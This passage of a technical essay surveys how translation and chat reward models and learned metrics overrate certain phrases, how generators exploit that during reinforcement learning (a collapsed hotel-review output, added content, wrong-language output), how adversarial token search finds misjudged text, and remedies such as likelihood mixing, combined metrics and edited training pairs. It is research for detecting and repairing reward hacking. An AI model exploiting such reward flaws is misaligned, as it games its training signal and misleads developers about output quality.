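The editing model also has its own style, which can affect the score. To control for this, Reber and colleagues proposed in 2024 having the editing model rewrite a text twice, first to remove a feature and then to restore it, and comparing the two rewrites. Both contain the editing model's style, so its effect largely cancels out. A simple program can insert a fixed phrase such as "united nations", which avoids the problem.

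To look for biases, He and colleagues sampled 50 pairs for each reward model. They kept an explanation only if it passed both tests and came from a pair in which the reward model and the human raters disagreed. For a reward model based on Mistral 7B, a language model condensed the surviving explanations into six biases:

- padding a response without adding content
- more formal or prestigious wording
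- repeating details from the prompt
- mentioning related topics that nobody asked about
- more assertive wording
- adding precise statements of uncertainty

Two of these are close to lexical shortcuts. The example of prestigious wording replaces "You can expect around 70% accuracy" with "You may anticipate an accuracy level of approximately 70%". The example of assertive wording only changes "can" to "should". But the explainer describes general habits, so a reward model that favoured only "anticipate" would look the same as one that favoured formal vocabulary. Testing individual words would distinguish them.

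Keeping only the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the raters removes features that humans also reward, which is sensible when the aim is to find errors. But it also removes any bias that the raters share. If the raters prefer the response with "delve" and the reward model scores it higher, the search discards the pair. The search could also miss an accidental association like that of "united nations", because the phrase occurs in good translations in the rating data, so the reward model's scores would match the raters' judgments nearly every time.

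### Searching for text that the reward model misjudges

A search can also begin with the scores and leave the explanation for later. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, generate chat responses token by token so that the reward model misjudges them. To find bad responses with high scores, they first train a generator on preferences with the labels reversed, so that it tends to write bad responses. At each step they take its $k$ most probable next tokens and choose the token $v$ that maximises

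$$r(x, [y_{<i}, v]) + \alpha \log \pi^-(v \mid x, y_{<i})$$

Here $y_{<i}$ is the text so far and $\pi^-$ is the generator with the reversed preferences. The first term favours tokens that raise the score, and the second keeps the text readable. The reward model was built to score complete responses, so its score for an unfinished one is approximate.

To find good responses with low scores, they use a generator trained on the normal preferences and look for tokens that lower the score. The printed formula for this case minimises the score plus the readability term. With a positive $\alpha$, this would favour improbable tokens, so the plus sign is presumably an error.

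Pathmanathan and Huang tested the search on 512 examples from each of two chat safety datasets, with reward models based on Mistral 7B. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the generated responses were good or bad as intended. The search was better at finding good responses with undeservedly low scores than random edits or prompting a language model with likely features. It was only about as effective as these simpler methods at finding bad responses with undeservedly high scores. The second result is the relevant one for overused phrases, because training pushes a generator toward high-scoring outputs even when the scores are undeserved.

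It was also easy to find flaws in these reward models, since they scored the right response higher on only 63% of ordinary test pairs for one dataset and 69% for the other.

As Pathmanathan and Huang say, the method finds failures but not the reasons for them. A researcher who suspects a lexical shortcut must still compare the phrases in the misjudged texts with those in the same generator's ordinary output, then run insertion tests on the phrases that stand out. The search is also limited to the $k$ most probable next words. If "united" is never among them in a text about football, the search can't find that "united nations" would have scored well there.

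Neither this search nor *RewardExplainer* has results for translation. The minimum risk training that produced the hotel review served a similar purpose there, since it led a generator to outputs that BLEURT overrated.

### Counting phrases in the generator's output

If a phrase has begun to spread, a program can find it by comparing how often each phrase appears in translations from before and after reinforcement learning. Both sets must come from the same source texts, because different topics would also change the vocabulary.

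Suppose that a system translates 3,000 sentences. "However" appears in 90 of the translations before training and in 150 afterwards. In 70 cases training added the word, and in 10 it removed it. If additions and removals were equally likely, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{80}$, so

$$z = \frac{70-10}{\sqrt{80}} \approx 6.7$$

This is far above the threshold of 4.4 for 10,000 phrases, which shows that training changed the use of the word. The references help determine whether the change is an improvement. If "however" appears in 95 of the 3,000 references, the starting system was about right and the trained one overuses the word. If it appears in 150, training may have corrected earlier underuse.

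A single reference translation reflects its translator's favourite words, so several independent translations of each source would give a better standard. For names and technical terms, a researcher can check the source directly, for example by counting how many uses of "united nations" in the translation have a counterpart there. As with peakiness, retraining with a different reward would help show whether the suspected reward caused the change.

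Different runs can favour different expressions, as Pang and colleagues saw, so it is better to count all phrases up to a certain length than to check only one suspected phrase. A program can then group phrases that nearly always occur together, such as "able to conduct" and "been able to conduct".

Frequency doesn't explain why a phrase spread. For that, one can compare the rewards of translations with and without it. Let $S$ be the set of sources for which the generator sampled both kinds:

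$$D(w) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S}\big[\bar R_{\text{with}}(x) - \bar R_{\text{without}}(x)\big]$$

Comparing translations of the same source removes differences in topic and difficulty. Developers who use GRPO already have several scored samples for every source, so the comparison takes almost no extra work. OpenAI similarly compared answers to the same task in its audit of the word "goblin".

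A positive $D$ may be justified, because the samples with the phrase may be better in other ways. To check this, human raters can score the same samples without knowing the rewards. If their scores favor the translations with the phrase as strongly as the rewards do, there is no sign of a shortcut. If $D$ is positive but the raters show no preference, there is good reason to run the insertion test. The comparison becomes impossible once training has gone so far that the generator always writes the phrase, so developers would need to save samples from early in the run.

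### Choosing among samples with a metric

A developer can look for weaknesses in a metric without training a generator on it. In 2022, Amrhein and Sennrich did this for COMET in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding samples a set $C$ of translations of one source. It compares each translation with all the others as if they were references and outputs the one with the highest average score:

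$$\hat y = \arg\max_{y \in C}\; \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y' \in C} M(x, y, y')$$

With COMET as the metric $M$, this selects translations that COMET scores highly. Any kind of error that COMET fails to detect should then be more common in these translations than in those selected by a metric that detects it. Amrhein and Sennrich examined translations between English and German and found too many wrong numbers and names in COMET's selections. They also altered numbers and names directly and found that COMET's scores did not fall enough.

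This evidence is unusually complete, because selection revealed the suspected fault and changes to the text confirmed it. COMET penalised wrong numbers and names too little. This fault is not a lexical shortcut, because COMET did not favour any particular number or name.

The method could also find overrated phrases. If a phrase appears in 1% of all samples but 7% of the selected translations, the metric favours either the phrase or something that accompanies it. Repeating the selection with chrF, which is not trained on ratings, would give a useful comparison. The test takes little compute because it doesn't require training the generator. Unlike minimum risk training, however, it can only find phrases that the generator already produces occasionally.

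### When a second metric has the same fault

Developers who train with one metric often check the result with another. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) examines when this check fails. It uses the term "metric interference" for cases where the same metric, or a related one, both influences a system's output and evaluates it. The metric can influence the output directly, as in MBR decoding, or through the training data or the reward.

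Tower-v2, a 7-billion-parameter translation model, translated the English-to-Chinese test set of WMT 2023. The baseline was greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token. The other outputs came from sampling 20 translations of each source and selecting one by MBR decoding with different metrics.

| Selected with | COMET | BLEURT | CometKiwi | xCOMET | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
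| Nothing (greedy decoding) | 87.22 | 72.89 | 81.23 | 87.27 | 43.23 |
| COMET | 88.38 | 72.55 | 81.95 | 87.95 | 39.75 |
| BLEURT | 87.06 | 74.33 | 81.65 | 87.61 | 38.91 |

*Scores from Pombal and colleagues. Higher is better.*

Selecting with COMET raised its own score and those of CometKiwi and xCOMET, which belong to the same family. A developer who used either of those two as a check would have reported an improvement. BLEURT, however, fell slightly, and chrF fell by 3.5 points. The disagreement between BLEURT and COMET was an exception, since selecting with either metric raised both scores in the other three translation directions.

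These averages don't show which metrics were right, because chrF could have fallen just because the selected translations use different words from the references. Pombal and colleagues therefore also examined individual translations. When they compared a larger Tower model with a smaller one, COMET and chrF moved in the same direction in more than 70% of cases. After selection with COMET, COMET rose and chrF fell for about a third of the translations. Where chrF did not change, COMET still rose by almost 2 points on average. Selection with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but by less.

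They found a similar distortion when they compared COMET's scores with human ratings from WMT 2024. When a system had used COMET to select its output, its lead over other systems was larger in COMET's scores than in the human ratings. A disagreement with human ratings is stronger evidence than a disagreement between two programs.

Most learned metrics share training data and have similar designs, so two metrics can reward the same unnecessary phrase. Suppose the phrase lowers the real quality of a translation by 1 point, but one metric gives it 2 undeserved points and a related metric gives it 1.5. The translation's score then rises by 1 point on the first metric and by half a point on the second. The second metric has a smaller error, but a developer using it would still wrongly conclude that the phrase improved the translation.

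Interference was milder when a metric was used only to select training data. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2B on 80,000 translations selected from 10 million using different metrics. Models again tended to score best on the metric used to select their data, or on related metrics, but on most other metrics they also outscored a model trained on a random sample.

The researchers propose MintAdjust to correct the distorted scores. Using translations from systems that the metric did not influence, they fit a model that predicts the metric's score from the scores of many other metrics. For a system that the metric did influence, the prediction replaces the actual score. They report that MintAdjust ranked translations and systems in WMT 2024 data more accurately than leading metrics for most language pairs. The correction relies on the other metrics being less biased, so it can't remove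 a bonus that all of them give to the same phrase.

The difference between the actual and the predicted score could also help to find overrated phrases, although Pombal and colleagues did not use it for this. If translations containing a phrase have COMET scores well above the prediction, that phrase would be a good candidate for an insertion test. However, if every metric in the comparison had learned from the same WMT ratings, the difference might be close to zero for the phrases that all of them overrate. Detecting those phrases requires something other than metrics trained on those ratings, such as human raters who compare matched translations with and without the phrase.

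## Reducing the effect

A developer who finds a phrase that the reward model overrates can constrain the generator, change the reward, or change the reward model's training data. Researchers designed most published fixes for worse failures, such as the hotel review and translations into the wrong language, and measured success with overall quality scores. Their effect on a single phrase has to be inferred from how each fix works.

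### Holding the generator back

The simplest adjustment is a larger KL weight. Raising $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.2 has the same effect at the optimum as halving the bonus. With a 1-point bonus, a phrase that started in 0.1% of translations would end up in 13% instead of 96%. But the larger penalty also shrinks real improvements.

A larger penalty can still be worthwhile if the overrated phrase is rare at the start and the improvements are not. Suppose a better wording also earns 1 point but already appears in 30% of translations. With $\beta = 0.2$ it still reaches 98.5%, so the larger penalty barely limits it. If it had started at 0.1%, the penalty would have held it back as much as the phrase.

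Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of a KL penalty in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and treated its scores as the "true" reward. They then trained generators on smaller reward models that had been trained on the large model's judgements. At a given distance from the starting model, generators with a KL penalty got higher scores from the small reward model than those without one, but no higher true reward. The penalty worked much like stopping the training early. They warned that the result might depend on their settings, and they did not study translation.

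Stopping training early takes no extra resources, but it requires a score that falls when the fault appears. With one of the reward models that He and colleagues tested, the BLEURT score rose and then fell in two of four settings, so a developer could have kept a version from near the peak. In the worst setting, the score fell from the start. If BLEURT overrates the same phrase as the reward model, its score may never fall.

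Yan and colleagues tied the generator to human translations instead. They combined minimum risk training with ordinary maximum likelihood training:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{MRT}} + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NLL}}$$

A smaller $\lambda$ gives the human references more weight. In tests on English to German with BLEURT, the combination that had produced the hotel review, scores on the other metrics fell less as the share of likelihood training grew, and $\lambda$ values of 0.4 and 0.6 worked best. At these values, BLEU and BERTScore (which compares word vectors and does not learn from ratings) stayed stable while the learned metrics rose. Training on BLEURT alone and stopping before the collapse gave larger gains on the learned metrics, but BLEU and BERTScore fell.

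A generator with a single choice, to write a phrase or not, illustrates why this should also restrain a phrase. Let $p$ be its probability of writing the phrase and $q$ the share of references that contain it. The reward pushes the generator's weight up by $\lambda\delta p(1-p)$, and the likelihood term pulls it back by $(1-\lambda)(p-q)$. They balance when

$$p - q = \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\,\delta\,p(1-p)$$

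If the references never use the phrase, the system eventually stops using it unless $\delta$ exceeds $(1-\lambda)/\lambda$, which is 0.67 for $\lambda = 0.6$ and 1.5 for $\lambda = 0.4$. BLEURT scores mostly lie between 0 and 1, so few phrases would raise the score that much. These thresholds are only a rough guide, because real likelihood losses add up over tokens and have a different scale from the metric.

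Overuse is harder to prevent for words that the references do use. Suppose "however" belongs in 3% of translations and adds an undeserved 0.5 points to the reward. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the generator would settle at using it in 5.7% of translations, almost twice as often as it should.

The main drawback of the method is that it needs reference translations, and many developers choose quality estimation as a reward because they have none.

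Developers can also block a phrase outright. OpenAI's instruction to Codex about goblins was softer because it allowed the word where it was relevant. A complete ban on "united nations" would ruin translations that need the phrase. Pang and colleagues expected other expressions to replace a blocked one, but did not test this.

Under the formula for the optimum, blocking one overused phrase can make another more common. Suppose that two phrases never occur together, each initially appears in 0.1% of translations, and the reward model gives them bonuses of 1 and 0.9. With $\beta = 0.1$, the first ends up in 71% of translations and the second in 26%. If the developer blocks the first phrase, the second rises to 89%.

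### Combining metrics

Yan and colleagues also trained English to German systems on two metrics at once, pairing BLEURT with either BERTScore or COMET. With either pair, the entropy of the output sentences was 11.55, the same as for the references, compared with 6.58 for BLEURT alone. The systems no longer repeated one sentence en masse, although entropy can't show whether they overused a phrase. Training on BLEURT and COMET together raised COMET and UniTE scores by about 14.5%, or 7 points, while scores on the metrics not fitted to ratings stayed about the same.

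Combining metrics worked here because the second metric gave the hotel review a bad score. During training on BLEURT alone, BERTScore had fallen by 107% and COMET even further, so averaging BLEURT with either of them would remove the reward for the review. BERTScore and BLEURT are both built on the pretrained model BERT, and their scores had a correlation of 0.82 for translation out of English, so metrics that share a base model don't necessarily share a particular fault. BERTScore is based on matching words in the translation with words in the reference, and few words in a hotel review have counterparts in a news article.

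Combining metrics is less likely to remove a lexical shortcut if the metrics learned from the same ratings. If they also started from the same pretrained model, they represent the phrase and its neighbours in similar ways, so they are likely to generalise similarly from those ratings. Averaging removes only the part of the error on which the metrics differ. If four metrics overrate a phrase by 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.3 points, their average still overrates it by 0.5 points.

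It therefore makes sense to include at least one metric that was not trained on ratings, such as chrF, even though it penalizes wording that differs from the reference. This again requires reference translations.

### Checking the translation against its source

Programs can detect some errors without using human ratings. He et al. gave a translation a reward of minus infinity if it was in the wrong language or if its length was unusual for its source. They set the length limits to cover only the most common half of the length ratios in their training translations. This excludes many good translations, but their method needs only one acceptable candidate out of eight. If each candidate had an independent 50% chance of passing, all eight would fail only 0.4% of the time.

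The rule worked in their worst case, NLLB on the languages with little training data. With it, the average BLEURT score rose to 65.9 instead of falling to 41.4. chrF, which is not a learned metric, also rose, to 49.8 instead of falling to 20.7. But with UniTE as the reward and NLLB on the better-resourced languages, BLEURT fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rule and to 60.5 with it. The researchers suspect that errors unrelated to length or language caused this. They also say that invented content is hard to identify and that language detection is unreliable for very small languages.

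Professional translators compared a Llama 2 system trained with the rule to its starting model. They rated the trained system at least as good in 92.5% of cases from English to Chinese and 87.3% from Chinese to English. This supports the training as a whole but is weak evidence of the rule's own effect, because the translators did not see the output of a system trained without the rule.

The length rule would miss most overused phrases. Adding "united nations" to a 20-word translation makes it 10% longer, which may well be within the limits, and substituting the phrase for two other words doesn't change the length.

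The reward that Liu and colleagues designed comes closer to checking individual words:

$$r(x,y) = \begin{cases} -25 & \text{if the language is wrong} \\ \mathrm{MetricX}(x,y) + 20\,F(x,y) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

To calculate $F$, a multilingual model turns each token of the source and the translation into a vector. A program pairs a source token with a translation token if their vectors are similar enough in both directions. Let $P$ be the number of pairs divided by the number of translation tokens, and $R$ the number of pairs divided by the number of source tokens. Then $F = 2PR/(P+R)$. Extra words in the translation lower $P$, and omissions from the source lower $R$.

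The researchers removed parts of the reward to see what each one contributed.

| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per translation | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 7.67% | 83.0 | 15.7 | 65.7 |
| MetricX only | 92.43% | 40.0 | 1.5 | 0.0 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79.1 | 12.4 | 70.8 |
| All three parts | 4.44% | 65.2 | 18.1 | 70.3 |

*Results from Liu and colleagues for LLaMAX3. The last two columns are averages for translation out of seven languages, and xCOMET counts output in the wrong language as worthless. References average 62.0 tokens.*

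The language check solved the most obvious problem. Adding word alignment then brought translation length close to that of the references and raised spBLEU by almost 6 points. According to the paper's text, the full reward was best on both quality scores, but in its table xCOMET is slightly higher without word alignment. spBLEU is probably the better guide here, since xCOMET shares many of MetricX's weaknesses.

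For Azerbaijani to Portuguese translation, human annotators preferred the new system to the starting model in 42% of comparisons and rated 34% as ties. For English to Kannada, they preferred it in 51% and rated 39% as ties. As in the earlier study, nobody compared the repaired system with one trained on a weaker version of the reward.

The weight on word alignment also has to be chosen with care. On validation data, spBLEU rose from 12.9 without word alignment to 18.3 with a weight of 5 and 19.7 with a weight of 20, then dropped to 16.7 with a weight of 25. The system may have begun to exploit loopholes in the alignment score. For example, words copied from the source align very well, so Liu and colleagues had to add a step that masks passages in another language before the program calculates $F$.

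An unsupported phrase lowers this reward only slightly. If the source and the translation have 20 tokens each and all of them match one to one, $F = 1$. Adding two tokens with no counterpart lowers $P$ to 20/22 and $F$ to 0.952, which reduces the reward by about 0.95 points. If MetricX overrates the phrase by more than that, inserting it still produces a net gain. With 60 tokens on each side, the reduction is only 0.33 points.

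The phrase is also not penalized if it aligns with something in the source. "United nations" could match "countries" or "international organisation", especially since the similarity threshold is only 0.001. "Conduct" would probably match whatever verb the source has. "However" is always a correct translation of "allerdings", so word alignment can't detect that a system never uses anything else.

### Judging the generator's latest outputs

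Checks like these are meant to outweigh the reward model's mistake, but they don't correct it. New ratings can correct it, because raters see how the generator now uses the phrase.

In the invented collection of 10,000 translations, all 60 that contained "united nations" were good. If raters added 90 bad translations containing the phrase, 60 of the 150 would be good, which matches the base rate of 40%. The phrase alone would then no longer predict whether a translation is good. A reward model that reads the source could also learn when the phrase belongs, because the ratings would include both good and bad translations that contain it.

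The number of translations raters must read depends on how common the phrase has become. If it appears in half of the generator's outputs, raters would find 90 examples in about 180 randomly chosen translations. If it appears in 1%, they would have to read about 9,000. A developer who already suspects the phrase can select the examples directly, but for an unknown phrase, new ratings are much more useful for repairing the fault once the phrase is common than for preventing it.

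Human evaluation is more expensive for translation than for most tasks because each language pair needs its own bilingual raters. He et al. limited their human evaluation to English and Chinese for this reason. Liu et al. tested more than 1,400 translation directions and had people evaluate two of them.

*RIVAL* replaces the raters with a stronger translation system. The researchers translated Chinese video subtitles into English with GPT-4o and with Qwen2.5-7B, the much smaller model they wanted to improve. They then trained a reward model to score the GPT-4o version higher. The reward model was right 99.5% of the time, but Qwen2.5-7B still learned to earn high rewards by adding content that was not in the source.

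The researchers then alternated between training the generator and training the reward model. After each round of reinforcement learning, the current generator translated the sources again, and these translations became the new "weak" half of the pairs. The reward model trained on these new pairs and some pairs from earlier rounds. In experiments with WMT data, the researchers also tried training the reward model to predict BLEU.

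| Stage | Subtitle accuracy | Subtitle CometKiwi | WMT BLEU, pairs only | WMT BLEU, pairs and predicted BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 2.52 | 64.03 | 31.50 | 31.50 |
| Round 1 | 2.69 | 65.22 | 33.34 | 34.76 |
| Round 2 | 3.28 | 66.27 | 31.74 | 38.62 |
| Round 3 | 3.06 | 66.49 | 30.14 | 39.39 |

*Results from *RIVAL*. GPT-4o judged the accuracy of the subtitles. The BLEU scores are for English to Chinese.*

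Updating the reward model clearly helped in the second round. In the third, accuracy fell while CometKiwi still rose slightly, so more rounds are not always better. With the BLEU prediction, the WMT scores improved in every round. But ordinary fine-tuning, a much simpler method, already reached a BLEU score of 38.77, so the advantage over it was small on that measure.

Against an overused phrase, the method should work quickly. Take 1,000 pairs, and suppose that only the generator's translation contains the phrase in 490 of them and only GPT-4o's in five. If the phrase were the reward model's only feature, the best-fitting weight would be

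$$w = \log\frac{5}{490} \approx -4.6$$

The reward model would now heavily penalize a phrase it used to reward. The generator might then avoid the phrase even where it belongs, until later pairs corrected the weight again. Reusing earlier pairs could reduce these swings.

By the same calculation, a word that GPT-4o writes more often than the generator does gets a positive weight, whether or not it improves the translation. A reward model with 99.5% accuracy may therefore have learned to recognise which model wrote a translation as much as how good the translation is. The subtitle evaluation would be unlikely to reveal this, because GPT-4o was also the judge and rated the accuracy of its own translations at 3.99. New human ratings would avoid this particular problem.

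### Teaching the reward model with edited pairs

A developer can also create pairs of texts whose correct ranking is known from how they were made. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes such a method, called Crome, for chat assistants. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one of them. The reward model learns to rank the better version higher. Other training pairs match two answers with an unrelated question and are labeled as ties, because neither answer is useful for that question.

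If $\Delta$ is the difference between the reward model's scores for two answers, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{\text{ranked}} \log\sigma(\Delta) \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{\text{ties}} \big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

The tie term is smallest when $\Delta = 0$, so the reward model has to ignore whatever distinguishes the two answers under the unrelated question. (The published formula has an extra minus sign in this term, which would push tied answers apart and is presumably a misprint.)

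Crome did not require the researchers to name any shortcuts in advance. A reward model based on Gemma 2 9B that compares answers in pairs reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench when trained with Crome, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary one and 82.5% for RRM, an earlier method that also uses unrelated answers. On the hardest chat questions, however, Crome scored below RRM in three of six comparisons.

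The evidence on robustness is more modest. The reWordBench test changes the wording or adds irrelevant material without changing which answer is better. Crome did best on 21 of the test's 23 kinds of change, but most of the sensitivity to irrelevant changes remained. Its accuracy was 19.8% lower than on RewardBench, compared with a drop of 21.5% for RRM.

Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of up to 32 answers. When there were 32 to choose from, GPT-4 preferred the answer selected by Crome in 45% of cases and the one selected by the ordinary reward model in 22%. The researchers did not train a generator on Crome's scores, which would have been a harder test.

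The tie pairs could be adapted to translation by matching a source with two translations that don't belong to it. This would train the reward model not to reward "united nations" when the whole translation is unrelated to the source. But the model could learn to give all unrelated translations the lowest score and still give the phrase a bonus in other translations. A generator that overuses the phrase usually translates most of the source properly, so its output would still get the bonus.

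It would be more direct to edit translations that otherwise match their sources. Suppose that the part of the reward that depends on the phrase is

$$w_1\,u(y) + w_2\,u(y)\,v(x)$$

where $u(y)$ is 1 if the translation contains "united nations" and $v(x)$ is 1 if the source mentions the organisation. One kind of pair inserts the phrase into translations of sources that don't mention it and labels the edited version as worse. These pairs push $w_1$ below zero. If the developer uses no others, $w_2$ gets no correction and the reward model may penalise the phrase everywhere, including in correct translations.

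The developer also needs pairs that reinforce the legitimate cue. For sources that do mention the organisation, the developer can replace "united nations" with "united countries" and again label the edited version as worse, which pushes $w_1 + w_2$ above zero. Together, the two kinds of pair train the reward model to favour the phrase only when the source mentions the organisation.

A program with a dictionary can produce both kinds for names and technical terms. It can't do so for "however", because a label on a single sentence can't show that a system overuses the word. The reward would have to depend on how often the system uses the word overall.

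Editing pairs in this way corrects only the phrases on the developer's list. OpenAI's filtering of training data for creature words had the same limitation. A tool such as *RewardExplainer* could extend the list, but it misses shortcuts that human raters share. Crome needs no list because it relies on a language model's judgments of quality, but it may inherit that model's preferences.

### An order of use

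It makes sense to start with remedies that don't require knowing which phrase is overused. A developer with reference translations can add likelihood training and combine a learned metric with one that is not fitted to ratings. Without references, the language check and word alignment are the best-supported options. Both sets of measures have prevented collapses in translation experiments, and neither requires new ratings.

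During training, the developer should save versions of the generator and compare their phrase counts with those of the starting model and, if possible, human translations. If a phrase spreads and an insertion test confirms that the reward model overrates it, retraining the reward model on edited pairs of both kinds is the most precise repair. It then seems safest to restart the generator from its original weights, since a generator that already overuses the phrase may continue to do so. Human ratings of recent outputs are worth paying for when the fault is too subtle for a program to label. A larger $\beta$ or a ban on the phrase can limit the damage in the meantime but doesn't correct the reward.

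The later steps have less evidence than the earlier ones. Crome has results for chat but not for translation, and the *RIVAL* experiments used GPT-4o in place of new human ratings. None of the translation experiments counted an overused phrase before and after a repair. Researchers could plant a known shortcut in MQM data, as Pang and colleagues did with Sudoku grids, and train one generator with each remedy. They could then count the phrase in translations that need it and in translations that don't, to measure how much overuse remained and how many correct uses each remedy had removed.
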